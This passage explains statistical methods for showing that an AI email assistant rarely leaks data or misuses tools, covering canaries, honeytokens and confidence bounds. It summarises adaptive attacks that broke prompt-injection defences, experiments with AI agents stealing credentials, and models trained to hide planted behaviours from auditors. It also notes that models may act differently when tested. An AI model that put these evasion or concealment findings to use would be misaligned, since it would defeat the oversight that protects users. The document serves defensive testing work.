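They started with texts that the models handled correctly, then added slightly altered versions, only some of which caused errors. The increase in neuron coverage differed by only about 0.3% on average between the versions that caused errors and those that did not. Coverage therefore rose mainly because the texts were new, which makes it a poor guide to errors. With a low threshold, the original texts had already activated every neuron in BERT, so coverage could not increase.

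Neuron coverage was a better indicator of variety, reflecting the diversity of the test inputs in 26 of 33 configurations and the balance between categories in 30. But using it to guide how new inputs were generated increased the number of error-causing inputs by less than 5%. High neuron coverage is therefore very weak evidence that a search would have found a violation.

### Testing as species discovery

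The developer also has to decide when to stop testing. In *Assurance in Software Testing*, Böhme (2018) describes meeting a company whose fuzzer was used to certify the security of medical devices. The certification scheme did not specify how much fuzzing was enough, so individual researchers decided, mostly from experience.

Böhme proposed borrowing a method from ecology. Biologists who collect insects in a rainforest can use the species they have found to estimate how much they have missed. In testing, each run is like one insect, and each distinct behaviour is a species. If n is the number of runs and f₁ is the number of behaviours seen exactly once, the Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next run will show a new behaviour is:

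f₁ / n

Suppose the developer runs 10,000 ordinary tasks and records the sequence of tools that the assistant uses in each. If 12 sequences occur exactly once, the estimated probability that the next run produces a new sequence is 12/10,000 = 0.0012, or about one in 830.

This works because the behaviour in any one run is absent from the other 9,999 only if it occurred exactly once, which is true of 12 of the 10,000 runs. If behaviour i has probability pᵢ, the average value of f₁/n is Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹, which is the chance that the last run shows a behaviour absent from the previous n − 1.

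Böhme uses this estimate to measure residual risk, the chance that further testing of the same kind would reveal something not yet seen. If no run has contained a violation, the first violation would count as a new behaviour, so the chance of a violation on the next run cannot exceed the chance of a new behaviour.

However, 0.0012 is only an estimate of that chance. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) cites a limit on its error, which holds with probability at least 1 − γ:

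error ≤ 1/n + 2.42 × √(ln(4/γ) / n)

With 10,000 runs and 95% confidence, the upper bound is roughly 5%, far above the Good–Turing estimate itself. If the detector can reliably recognise the violation, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.03% from the same 10,000 clean runs. The Good–Turing estimate is more useful for behaviours that nobody thought to list, and for judging whether more testing is likely to reveal anything.

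Böhme also gives formulas for predicting the benefit of more testing. Let f₂ be the number of behaviours seen exactly twice. The estimated number of unseen behaviours is f₀ = f₁²/(2f₂), and the chance of a new behaviour after m more runs is approximately:

(f₁/n) × (n × f₀ / (n × f₀ + f₁))ᵐ⁺¹

If six of the assistant's tool sequences occurred exactly twice, then f₀ = 144/12 = 12. Another 10,000 runs should then reduce the estimate from 0.0012 to about 0.0004.

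### What counts as a new behaviour

These estimates depend on how testers group behaviours. Most runs will soon look familiar if the developer groups them by which tools the assistant used, but almost every run will look new if each differently worded reply counts as a new behaviour. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) shows this effect in items that language models generated, grouped by shared words. With the finest grouping, nearly every item counted as its own species, and f₁/n stayed close to 1.

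*Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) therefore treats the choice of groups as a key part of its method, which uses Good–Turing techniques to estimate how well data covers the conditions a machine-learning system will meet. The groups need to separate cases that differ in reliability. For the email assistant, sending a file to a colleague and sending it to a stranger should count as different behaviours, even though both use the same tool.

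In *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) focus on new types of failure. Their definition can take existing fixes into account, so that a failure counts as new only if those fixes would not have prevented it. This suits a developer who repairs the assistant during testing, as long as someone can correctly judge whether a fix would have prevented a failure.

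### Checking the results repeatedly

Developers usually check results as they come in and stop testing once the results seem good enough. This makes an ordinary confidence bound unreliable, because someone who keeps checking has many chances to stop on a misleadingly good result. Li and colleagues designed a bound that stays valid however often developers check the results.

Their method imagines a gambler who starts with one unit of money and bets that the chance of a new type of failure is below some value u. Each run multiplies the gambler's money by:

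1 + λ(u − Z)

Here Z is 1 if the run contains a new type of failure and 0 otherwise, and λ, between 0 and 1, sets the size of the bet. As long as the true chance is at least u, the bets do not favour the gambler, who has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20 units. If the gambler reaches 20 units, the developer can stop with 95% confidence that the chance has fallen below u.

For example, with u = 0.01, λ = 1 and no new failures, the money reaches 20 units after about 300 runs, which matches the rule of three. But a single new failure would wipe out 99% of it. Since new failures are common early in testing, Li and colleagues average over gamblers with different bet sizes and starting times.

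The method was tested on recorded sessions of coding agents, with the failures sorted into 538 types. The chance of a new type of failure started at about 15%, and it took an average of 3,045 sessions to certify that the chance was below 10%. The method's bound was still tighter than the Good–Turing bounds used for comparison.

Using a cheap automated judge for most sessions reduced the average number of trusted labels needed from 3,045 to 896 but increased the number of sessions to 8,943. The method also gives every new type of failure the same weight, whether it is a formatting error or a leak of someone's medical records.

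### Why these estimates do not cover attackers

The Good–Turing estimate assumes that future inputs come from the same generator as the test inputs and that each input is independent of the others. Feedback-guided fuzzing breaks the second assumption because earlier results affect later inputs. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) tested the estimates with a feedback-guided fuzzer on six ordinary programs for a total of 8.2 months. The estimation errors were reasonably small and shrank as testing continued.

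The assistant's developer can avoid the problem by using a guided search to look for violations and a separate random sample of realistic tasks to estimate the violations that remain.

The estimate also excludes anything the generator cannot produce. Böhme gives the example of a phone app that fails only when the battery is low. A fuzzer that cannot simulate a low battery will never discover this failure. Similarly, a fuzzer that changes only the text of emails will not find a violation caused by a malicious calendar invitation.

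Attackers break the first condition because they choose their inputs deliberately and can reuse any trigger they find. Böhme limits the estimate to attackers who have no more resources than the tester and whose fuzzer is no more efficient than the tester's. A developer can rarely be sure that real attackers fit that description.

### What a failed attack campaign is worth

For attackers, a more relevant test is whether skilled people can break the system when they adapt their methods to it. The whole campaign again counts as one trial. Let q₁ be the chance that the campaign succeeds against an unsafe system, and q₀ the chance that it succeeds against an acceptable one. Kaur measures the evidence from one failed campaign in bits:

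|log₂[(1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀)]|

Each bit doubles the odds that the system is acceptable. The first row below is Kaur's illustration from earlier, and the second, also from Kaur, shows why q₀ matters:

| q₁ | q₀ | Evidence from one failure | Effect of one failure on the odds | Effect of five independent failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 3.17 bits | 9 times | About 59,000 times |
| 0.9 | 0.85 | 0.58 bits | 1.5 times | About 7.6 times |

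Both kinds of campaign break 90% of unsafe systems, but the second kind also breaks most acceptable ones. Five failures to break a system with the second kind are therefore weaker evidence that the system is acceptable than one failure with the first. The earlier standard requires results at least 100 times as probable from an acceptable system as from an unsafe one. To meet it, the developer would need three failures of the first kind or 12 of the second.

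For a strict claim that a forbidden tool never runs, a system is acceptable only if no campaign can make the tool run. With an exact detector, the probability q₀ that a campaign reports a violation in an acceptable system is close to zero. If the probability q₁ that it reports one in an unacceptable system is 0.9, a campaign that finds no violation multiplies the odds that the system is acceptable by about ten.

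These calculations assume that every campaign starts afresh, with a different operator and no shared information. Five teams that all try the same published attacks provide much less evidence than five that work independently. The developer also has to measure q₁ on a system known to have the weakness, as a later section explains. If the real system behaves differently when it recognises a test, that measurement will make the real system's clean results look more convincing than they are.

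### Adaptive attacks on published defences

Tests with a fixed set of attacks can have a very low q₁. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) retested 12 published defences, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. Most of the 12 failed more than 90% of the time against attacks adapted to them.

Two of the defences were meant to keep the model focused on the user's instructions. AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded against them as little as 1% of the time, while an adaptive automated search succeeded more than 95% of the time. Nasr and colleagues also ran a contest with more than 500 participants, who found 265 successful attacks on one of these defences and 178 on the other. In the contest scenarios, participants succeeded every time and the fixed attacks never did.

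Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers a large computing budget because they wanted to know whether the defences could be broken, not how much it would cost. They found that the near-zero results from the original tests were almost worthless as evidence that the defences would withstand a determined attacker. Because the budget was so large, their results do not show how often ordinary criminals would succeed.

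*Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* reports a similar reversal with GPT-4.1-mini. Under a standard attack, the best single instruction-based defence reduced forbidden tool calls from 99% to 0%. An automated search then tried 50 variations and found one that worked in every trial.

The same kind of search found nothing against Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 in 900 queries over 20 rounds. Because each round built on the previous one, those queries count as one failed campaign rather than 900 trials. The search succeeded against GPT-4.1-mini, so the method can work, but that success does not establish q₁ for a model that is harder to attack.

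The developer of the email assistant wanted each serious campaign to have at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of success. By the rule of three, showing this directly would take about 30,000 independent campaigns, all unsuccessful, by attackers as capable as the real ones. A few expert campaigns can expose serious weaknesses, but the developer has to rely mainly on restrictions enforced in code to keep the chance of success that low.

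## Canaries and planted violations: checking that a leak would be noticed

A search may find no violations because the assistant behaved well, or because it leaked something and nobody noticed. To tell these apart, testers plant material they can recognise later. They can put a fake password in the assistant's mailbox and watch for it in outgoing messages, or insert a random number into a model's training data and check whether the model memorised it. They can also plant known violations and count how many the test finds.

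### Where to put a canary

A canary is a unique marker planted in data so that its later appearance reveals a leak. It must be long and random enough that it won't turn up by chance. Security engineers call a canary a honeytoken when it looks worth stealing, like a fake password or cloud credential. In principle, no honest user has a reason to use one, so any use is suspicious.

The email assistant's developer could plant a different canary in each source of private data:

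| Location of the canary | What its appearance elsewhere would reveal |
|---|---|
| The developer's instructions | The assistant disclosed its prompt |
| A message in the mailbox | The assistant passed on the contents of an email |
| A private file | The assistant passed on the contents of a file |
| A fake credential | Someone obtained the credential and tried it |

Unique canaries make it possible to trace a leak. According to KBY Technologies' *Dragos Canary Prompts Found Theft at Three AI Providers*, the security firm Dragos sent out about two million prompts, each with its own fake secrets. Attackers used some of the secrets, and Dragos traced the thefts to three AI providers. Some of the stolen prompts had been sent with a setting that told the provider not to retain them.

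A canary is useless if the thief never comes across it. In *Optional Traps*, Ghifiardi (2026) set small AI agents to steal records from a mock database service that accidentally revealed its access key. When decoys sat beside the exposed key, the agent ignored them in both sessions and took the real key. Ghifiardi then replaced the exposed key with a canary, and a second model used it in 19 of 20 sessions. This is a reason to put the email assistant's canaries in messages and files it reads for ordinary tasks, not in a folder it never opens.

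With the weakness in place, the agent stole the records in all 20 sessions. After Ghifiardi removed the weakness, the agent stole nothing in 20 sessions, with or without a canary. The canary added an alarm that identified the attacker and cut off its access, but it did not prevent any thefts that an ordinary repair would have allowed.

It also produced a false alarm in another experiment, where a legitimate agent used the canary instead of the correct key it had been given in its instructions, and the service locked it out. The email assistant could make the same mistake with a fake password, so an alarm should lead to an investigation and a reversible response, such as a temporary lockout.

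### Matching and alerting

The simplest detector searches outputs for the exact canary, but one changed character is enough to defeat it. *AgentFairBench* (2026), a test of discrimination by AI agents, uses a more tolerant rule to check whether models have seen its test data. It first looks for an exact match, ignoring capital letters and extra spaces. It then compares the canary with every stretch of text of the same length, using the similarity score:

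similarity = 1 − (number of single-character edits / length of the longer string)

A score of at least 0.85 counts as a match. The canary has 28 characters, so a copy with four edits still matches, with a score of 0.857, but a copy with five edits scores 0.821 and does not.

Lowering the threshold would catch more altered canaries but also cause more false alarms. Chauhan and Revankar (2026), in *Caught in the Act(ivation)*, set their threshold by running the detector on ordinary outputs that contain no leak. To limit false alarms to 1%, they would choose a threshold that only about 1% of these outputs exceed. The limit holds for new outputs if they resemble the ones used for calibration.

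The email assistant would need a much lower limit on false alarms, and keeping them to 1 in 100,000 would require about 100,000 ordinary outputs for calibration. This procedure uses only harmless outputs, so it doesn't measure missed leaks.

A marker can also be hidden in a document's text so that it survives copying. *Safeguarding LLMs Against Misuse and AI-Driven Malware Using Steganographic Canaries* (Raz, Putrevu and colleagues, 2026) presents markers that an AI service could recognise when someone uploads the document. Every marker survived ordinary handling, and the best design still worked 97% of the time after changes aimed at removing it. Combining incompatible ways of hiding the marker reduced that figure to zero.

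Other alarms go off when someone uses the canary, wherever it leaked. *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys* (hrbrmstr, 2026) describes fake cloud credentials planted on decoy servers. One operator stole 53 of them over six days and tried to use them within ten seconds of each theft. This kind of alarm can reveal a leak through a channel nobody was watching. Encoding the credential does not prevent detection, because the thief has to decode it before using it. But the alarm does not go off if the thief never tries the credential.

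Honeytokens can also guard against the agent itself. Anthropic's *Containing AI agents with honeytokens* (2026) combines them with hooks in the process that runs the model, to detect and stop agents that exceed their assigned scope or escape their sandboxes.

### Why two canary checks missed almost every leak

Vigil and Rebuff are open-source tools for detecting prompt injection. Each can place a random canary before the developer's instructions and raise an alarm if the canary appears in the model's reply. In *Enhancing Security in LLM Applications*, Gakh and Bahsi (2025) tested these checks on a document assistant built on GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model. They used 11,000 attacks, 1,000 in each of 11 classes, and had first confirmed that every attack made the assistant reveal its instructions.

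| Canary check | Share of leaks detected, by class of attack |
|---|---|
| Vigil, default | 0% |
| Vigil, canary moved inside the instructions | 0% |
| Rebuff, default | 0% to 1% |
| Rebuff, with an added explanation of the canary | 41% to 94% |

The model repeated its instructions but left out the canary. Gakh and Bahsi suspect that it didn't treat the canary as part of the instructions. Vigil surrounds its canary with symbols that the model seemed to treat as comment markers, which would explain why moving the canary did not help.

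They modified Rebuff to tell the model that the canary is a secret, to be included only if someone asks for the model's instructions. This raised the average detection rate to about 72%, but the check then relied on the model to follow the new instruction during an attack. Searching replies for the developer's instructions themselves would avoid that reliance, although it would miss instructions that the model had translated or encoded.

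A canary reveals a leak only if the model copies it along with the private data. The developer of the email assistant should therefore make the canary a natural part of that data, such as a fictitious account number in the middle of a message. Testing the leak check with known leaks is just as important. Without such a test, Vigil's users could easily have taken the absence of an alert as a sign that their instructions were safe.

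### Credential canaries and slow leaks

Agents often have real credentials in their context, and an attacker who can't tell them from canaries may take a canary by mistake. Suppose there are m real credentials and k canaries, and the attacker takes one at random. If β is the chance that the detector misses a leaked canary, Chauhan and Revankar give the probability of detection as:

P(detection) = k / (m + k) × (1 − β)

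With one real password, three canaries and a 1% miss rate, the chance of detection is about 74%. Even with a perfect detector, a 99% chance would require 99 canaries for each real password. The formula assumes that the attacker cannot tell the real password from the canaries. If a label in the context shows which password opens the user's account, the attacker can avoid the canaries.

Slow leaks, like the reset code disclosed one digit at a time, are harder to catch. Chauhan and Revankar wrote 50 artificial conversations of 20 turns each, with small leaks spread over four to eight turns. A canary check detected 6% of the attacks. A monitor that added up estimates of how much each reply revealed detected 90%, typically by the ninth turn, without blocking any harmless conversations. It missed attacks that finished before the total reached its limit, and an attacker could reset the total by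 starting a new conversation.

The prototype has a more serious gap for an email assistant. It checks text replies but not the arguments of tool calls, and the assistant sends mail through a tool call. The prototype's developer would need to apply the same checks to every tool call before the call runs.

### Whether an attacker can recognise a canary

Chauhan and Revankar tested the realism of their canaries with statistical methods, including character frequencies, format checks and a small classifier, but did not ask a language model to pick out the fakes. In *PHANTOM*, Weinberg (2026) found that honeytokens containing an organisation's own domain and service names scored 0.78 for believability, compared with 0.58 for generic ones. But a formula calculated these scores, including the part labelled "human acceptance", so they are not evidence that people or models would be fooled.

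More direct evidence comes from honeypots, which are decoy computers or services. In an experiment in *Rouxii* (Cordeiro, Mongardini and Vasilomanolakis, 2026), AI attackers identified 19% of honeypots without special guidance and 97% when told how to recognise them. They mistook the real service for a honeypot in only 0.7% of their verdicts on it.

Canary passwords may be harder to spot than fake services, because a password contains much less information than a service does. If the real passwords are random strings, the developer can generate the canaries with the same program, making the two indistinguishable as strings. An attacker could then recognise a canary only from its surroundings, such as an account that nobody has ever used.

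### How much a silent alarm is worth

If no alarm goes off during a test, the canary did not appear in any watched channel in a form the detector could recognise. The assistant could still have paraphrased the message that contained the canary, sent only the last four digits of an account number, or leaked a different message. It could also have leaked the canary through an unwatched channel.

Chauhan and Revankar's canary detector, used alone, caught only 30% of a mixture of public attacks. If an alarm catches 30% of leaks and never goes off by mistake, its silence after an attack multiplies the odds that nothing leaked by 1/0.7, or about 1.4. If it caught 95% instead, its silence would multiply those odds by 20. The developer has to know how often the alarm would catch a leak before treating its silence as evidence.

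### Exposure: testing whether a model memorised a planted string

Canaries can also reveal whether a model has memorised private data from its training. Carlini, Liu and colleagues introduced the standard measure, called exposure, in *The Secret Sharer* (2019). To measure it, a developer:

1. Picks a random string from a known set R, such as all nine-digit numbers.
2. Inserts it into the training data in a sentence such as "My account number is …".
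3. Trains the model.
4. Ranks every string in R by how likely the model considers it as an ending to that sentence.

Exposure compares the planted string's rank with the size of the set:

exposure = log₂|R| − log₂(rank)

There are a billion nine-digit numbers, and log₂ of a billion is about 29.9. If the planted number ranks first, log₂(1) is zero, so the exposure is at its maximum of about 30 bits. At rank 1,000, it is about 20 bits. Someone guessing numbers in the order the model ranks them would need 1,000 attempts, compared with an average of about 500 million without the model.

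If the model has learned nothing about the number, every rank is equally likely. The chance of an exposure of at least b bits is then about 2⁻ᵇ, so a result of 20 bits or more would happen by luck about once in a million trials.

Exposure can therefore reveal memorisation that a simple reproduction test, like the one used on VaultGemma, would miss. A model that ranks a planted number 1,000th out of a billion would probably never write it unprompted, but it has clearly retained a lot of information about the number.

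Ranking a billion strings takes a lot of compute, so an auditor might compare the canary with a random sample instead. This limits the exposure that the auditor can demonstrate directly from the ranking. With 1,000 alternatives, even a canary that ranks first demonstrates only about 10 bits of exposure.

The result also depends on the kind of canary. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) compared two designs in a single training run of a language model, with each canary appearing only once in the data. A marker called the Gaussian Watermark revealed much more leakage than a canary based on a rare token. A standard test on ordinary text without canaries detected nothing. An auditor using only that test could have wrongly concluded that the model retained nothing from text it had seen once.

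### How canary audits test a privacy guarantee

Differential privacy, the limit on how much one record can change a system's results, gives an upper bound on privacy loss in the form of the parameter ε. A canary audit gives a lower bound. The auditor tosses a coin to decide whether to include the canary, runs the system, and then tries to tell from the output whether the canary was there. After many runs, the auditor calculates two rates:

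- The true positive rate, TPR, is the share of runs with the canary in which the auditor says it was present.
- The false positive rate, FPR, is the share of runs without the canary in which the auditor says it was present.

If δ, the small allowance in the definition, is zero, differential privacy requires TPR ≤ e^ε × FPR. The same limit applies to the runs in which the auditor says the canary was absent. Together, these conditions give:

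ε ≥ max{ln(TPR / FPR), ln((1 − FPR) / (1 − TPR))}

Suppose the true positive rate is estimated at 60% and the false positive rate at 10%. If these estimates were exact, ε would have to be at least ln(6), or about 1.8, which would refute a developer's claim that ε is 1. But if they came from 50 runs with the canary and 50 without, the lower bound on ε at 95% confidence would be about 0.7, which is too low to refute the claim.

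*ContextLeak* (Choi, Cao and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to private examples placed in a model's prompt. The email assistant's situation is similar, because its private data is also in its prompt. The audit is essentially a statistical version of the paired test for noninterference.

The canaries were of three kinds: random strings of letters and digits, rare words, and false statements, such as the claim that the sun rises in the west. The random strings worked most consistently. When the strongest combination of canary and question was used, none of the prompt-based defences tested stopped the auditor from telling whether the canary was present, and neither did a filter that used GPT-5 to look for leaks.

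An ordinary prompt injection attack had failed against that filter, leaving the auditor about 50% accurate, no better than guessing. The attack was meant to extract private text, whereas the canary audit needed only a measurable difference in the output. The weaker attack made a leaking system look private, which shows why a failed audit doesn't establish an upper bound on leakage.

Choi and colleagues also audited methods with formal privacy guarantees. The leakage they measured rose as the permitted ε increased, but at high values it stayed well below the theoretical limit. They traced much of this gap to the way the methods divide the private examples among several model calls and combine the answers, which hides a single canary even without added noise. When they used only one group of examples, the measured leakage came close to the limit. A gap between measured leakage and the theoretical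 limit can therefore mean either that the attack is weak or that the guarantee is too pessimistic.

### Error seeding and its failure at zero

Software engineers sometimes plant faults in a program to estimate how many real ones remain, a method called error seeding. Suppose they plant S faults, and a test finds s of them along with n real faults. If the test is equally good at finding both kinds, the estimated total number of real faults is:

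N = n × S / s

For example, if a test finds 15 of 20 planted faults and six real ones, the estimated total of real faults is 6 × 20/15 = 8, so about two remain undiscovered.

The formula is uninformative when the test finds no real faults, which is the case that matters most for a claim of absence. n is then zero, so the estimate is zero whether the test found one of the 20 planted faults or all of them.

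The useful measure is s/S, the share of planted cases that the detector finds. These cases are positive controls, meaning they are known to contain the violation and are used to check that the test can find it. If a detector flags 15 of 20 planted violations, its estimated miss rate is 25%. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval is wide, running from 51% to 91% for the share found and so from 9% to 49% for the miss rate.

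A cautious developer would assume that the detector misses about half of all violations, which roughly doubles any bound on the true violation rate, as the next section explains. If the detector found 150 of 200 planted violations, the interval for its detection rate would narrow to 68–81%. If it found all 20 in a set of 20, the upper bound on its miss rate would still be about 14%.

### Testing the search and the detector separately

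A test can miss a violation because its inputs never trigger it, or because the detector fails to recognise it. These problems need different positive controls. The developer could check the dosing-advice detector by mixing known examples into the assistant's logs, including short replies, other languages and doses described without numbers. The developer could check whether testers can find inputs that trigger a violation by giving them a version of the assistant with a known weakness, such as a permission check that lets one forbidden tool through.

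The second kind of control estimates q₁, the chance that an attack campaign succeeds against an unsafe system. If a campaign triggers the violation 90% of the time and the detector flags 75% of violations, the whole test catches about 68% of unsafe systems, assuming each campaign triggers at most one violation and the two chances are independent.

Feng and Stiller used their planted 16-character secrets to measure how much a limited search misses. They tested 48 combinations of a secret and a trained model on every prompt in a set of 4,096. In 30 combinations, at least one prompt made the model reveal the secret. They calculated that a tester who tried only 256 randomly chosen prompts would have missed every leak in 41% of those 30 combinations.

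Most of these misses came from combinations with seven or fewer leaking prompts. When only one prompt out of 4,096 leaks, a random search has to try 3,892 for a 95% chance of finding it. If 256 randomly chosen prompts produce no leak, the 95% upper confidence limit is 46 leaking prompts in the set.

Feng and Stiller also tried choosing prompts according to which earlier ones had leaked. This method found more leaking prompts once it had found the first, but it still missed 43% of the leaking combinations in a typical run because it had no useful feedback before the first leak. VeriGrey's tool-call feedback avoids this problem because it is available before any violation occurs.

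Testers also have to check that a planted violation is there. In the other 18 combinations, none of the 4,096 prompts produced the secret, and Feng and Stiller did not test whether those models had retained it. Counting these combinations as failures of the search would have exaggerated its miss rate. The researchers also ran 16 negative controls on models never trained on the secrets and found no leaks. Such controls show whether a test reports violations that don't exist.

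A positive control can also help explain a clean result. In Ghifiardi's main experiment, the agent stole the records in all 20 sessions when the weakness was present, so its complete failure after the repair was good evidence that the repair had worked. In another experiment, groups of agents stole nothing from the protected service, but in one group all 90 attempts went to an address that didn't exist, so those agents might also have stolen nothing from an unprotected service.

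### Audits of models with planted behaviours

Researchers can plant more complex behaviours in the same way. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 language models with hidden behaviours, such as deferring too readily to the user or secretly favouring a particular country. The models covered 14 behaviours in all and did not reveal them when asked directly. The researchers built an AI agent that investigated the models with various tools. The most effective tools used other models to write a wide variety of prompts for the model under investigation.

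The way researchers planted a behaviour strongly affected how easily an audit exposed it. Models trained on artificial documents were easier to audit than models trained on demonstrations of the behaviour. Better adversarial training against disclosing the behaviour made auditing even harder.

A single detection rate for an audit method can therefore be misleading. If the developer planted a weakness using only artificial documents, the resulting q₁ might be far too high for weaknesses that arose in other ways. Using several planting methods and reporting results for each is better. The number of models also overstates the variety of the evidence, because 56 models with 14 behaviours provide fewer than 56 independent examples of how a model can go wrong.

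### Do planted violations resemble natural ones?

A miss rate measured this way applies to real violations only if they are about as hard to find as planted ones, which is often doubtful. People tend to plant violations they can imagine, and a detector designed by the same people will probably recognise them. The developer might plant 20 replies containing "take two tablets" and find them all, while the detector misses a real reply that tells the user to "do the same as last time, but double it".

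An unrepresentative planted item matters less in audits of memorisation, because a canary that is easier to memorise than ordinary text makes a model look leakier than it is, which is a fairly safe mistake. But a planted violation that is unusually easy to detect lowers the measured miss rate and makes the assistant look safer than it is.

Real violations from earlier versions of the assistant, or from similar products, make better controls than invented ones, but they are still biased towards violations that somebody noticed. The developer can partly correct for this by asking people who did not design the detector to write new cases, and by not telling the testers which cases are planted. If the detector finds 95% of the obvious cases but only 60% of the subtle ones, the developer should use the 60% figure, unless there is good evidence that real violations are usually obvious.

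A model that recognises a planted case as part of a test may treat it differently from a natural one. It might reveal a password that looks fake but protect a real one, or the reverse. Generating canaries the same way as real credentials reduces this problem for leaks. The problem is harder to solve for hidden behaviours, since nobody has a representative collection of natural cases to compare with the planted ones.

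## What zero violations in n trials shows

Suppose the developer runs the email assistant on 3,000 realistic tasks and the detector flags no violations. If the trials are independent and the detector recognises every violation, how high the violation rate could still be depends on the number of trials.

### The exact bound and the rule of three

If each trial has probability p of containing a violation, the probability that all n trials are clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound U is the rate at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

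(1 − U)ⁿ = 0.05, so U = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If the true rate is above U, a clean result is even less likely. A developer who reports U after a clean test will therefore understate the true rate in at most 5% of tests. This is the zero-violation case of the Clopper–Pearson interval, a standard exact confidence interval for proportions.

The rule of three, which Hanley and Lippman-Hand set out in 1983, comes from the same formula. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, so U is close to 3/n when n is large. For 20 trials, the rule gives 15% and the exact bound is 13.9%, while for 3,000 trials both give 0.1%. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6. If one violation occurs, the 95% bound rises to about 4.7/n.

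*Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026) applies the bound to software that flags AI-written text. To show that the software wrongly flags fewer than 0.1% of human-written documents, testers must run it on at least 2,995 of them without a false alarm. Even that result does not rule out errors in use.

### How often an unsafe system passes

Kaur calculates the chance that a system with a given violation rate produces a clean result anyway. The table sets these chances, in per cent, beside the upper bound for each test size:

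| Clean trials | 95% upper bound | Passes if rate is 1% | Passes if rate is 0.1% | Passes if rate is 0.01% | Passes if rate is 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 1.2% | 8.1 | 77.9 | 97.5 | 99.8 |
| 520 | 0.57% | 0.5 | 59.4 | 94.9 | 99.5 |
| 2,100 | 0.14% | under 0.1 | 12.2 | 81.1 | 97.9 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | under 0.1 | under 0.1 | 36.8 | 90.5 |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | under 0.1 | under 0.1 | under 0.1 | 36.8 |

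AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. A model that complies with one such request in 1,000 would pass it 59.4% of the time. Seven of the eight test suites that Kaur examined are large enough that a model with a 1% compliance rate would pass less than 5% of the time. Even the largest, with 2,100 prompts, is too small to do the same for a rate of 0.1%.

The email assistant's developer tolerates ten dosing replies in a million tasks, a rate of 1 in 100,000. Showing this with 95% confidence takes about 300,000 clean trials. The target for private data is 1 in 100 million, which takes about 300 million. (The earlier figure of 460 million was for a harder task, separating that rate from one twice as high by a factor of 100.)

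Even a leak-free test as long as the assistant's whole service life would fall far short of showing that it meets the private-data target. After a million tasks without a leak, the upper bound on the leak rate is about 3 in a million. At that rate, the next million tasks would contain three leaks on average, with a 95% chance of at least one.

If a claim tolerates some violations, one violation during the test can be evidence for the lower of two rates. In Kaur's figures for 520 trials, one violation shifts the odds towards a rate of 0.5% over 1% by a factor of nearly seven, because a rate of 1% would produce about five violations on average. Between 0.05% and 0.1%, one violation shifts the odds towards the higher rate by a factor of 1.5.

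### Bayesian estimates and their priors

A confidence level does not give the probability that the true rate is below some limit. Calculating that probability requires a prior, which specifies how likely each possible rate was before the test. Bayes' rule then multiplies the prior weight of each rate p by (1 − p)ⁿ, the chance of seeing no violations in n trials at that rate. *Zero-Failure Testing of Binary Classifiers* (Ivrissimtzis, Concannon and colleagues, 2024) describes this as a well-established alternative in engineering, where testers often certify a product after a set number of trials without a failure.

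With a uniform prior, every rate from 0 to 1 is equally likely at the start. After n clean trials, the probability density of p is (n + 1)(1 − p)ⁿ. Averaging (1 − p)ᵐ over that density gives the chance that the next m trials will be clean as well:

(n + 1) / (n + m + 1)

After a million clean tasks in testing, the next million therefore have about a 50% chance of being clean. Raising that chance to 99% takes about 99 million clean tasks in testing. The upper bound gives a larger figure, 300 million, because it uses the highest rate that is still plausible after the test, whereas this calculation averages over all the possible rates.

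The answer can depend heavily on the prior. Suppose the developer initially thinks it equally likely that a violation is impossible and that it can happen. After 520 clean trials, the probability that it is impossible depends on how often a faulty assistant would misbehave:

| Assumed rate if violations can happen | Probability that they are impossible, after 520 clean trials |
|---|---|
| Any rate from 0 to 1, all equally likely | 99.8% |
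| 1 in 1,000 | 63% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 50.1% |

The 99.8% depends on the assumption that a faulty assistant would usually misbehave often, and 520 trials can easily rule out frequent misbehaviour. If a faulty assistant would rarely commit violations, the test barely changes the developer's opinion. A developer who uses this method should therefore show how the result changes under less favourable priors.

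### The 1993 arguments against relying on testing alone

Engineers faced the same problem with aircraft software, which is commonly required to have less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. In 1993, Butler and Finelli calculated in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* how long testers would wait, on average, to see a failure in a system with a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. The answer was 10 billion hours, or more than 1.1 million years. Running 10,000 copies at once would reduce that to 114 years.

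Fixing bugs as they appear does not shorten testing enough to make it practical. Butler and Finelli examined six programs whose developers had removed bugs one at a time. In one program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would need 23 repairs to meet the aircraft requirement, and the last bug alone would take about 340,000 years to appear.

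Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, explain that testing tends to reveal the most frequent faults first, so the remaining faults are rarer and removing each one improves reliability less. In one military-style command and control system, after 40 failures, the total testing time was 22 times the estimated average time to the next failure. After 130 failures, it was 70 times. They also cite data from large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in every 5,000 years of running.

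According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for the most critical software but states that demonstrating ultra-high reliability this way is very difficult.

The argument is weaker for an email assistant than for a flight controller. Butler and Finelli allowed one exception, for systems that receive inputs slowly but run quickly in tests. If a system received one input a day and each test took a tenth of a second, testing to the same requirement would take only 1.3 years. They set this case aside because few real-time systems are like that, but the email assistant's developer can also test quickly, by running thousands of copies at once. If each task took 30 seconds and cost one cent, 10,000 copies would finish 300 million tasks in about ten days for $3 million.

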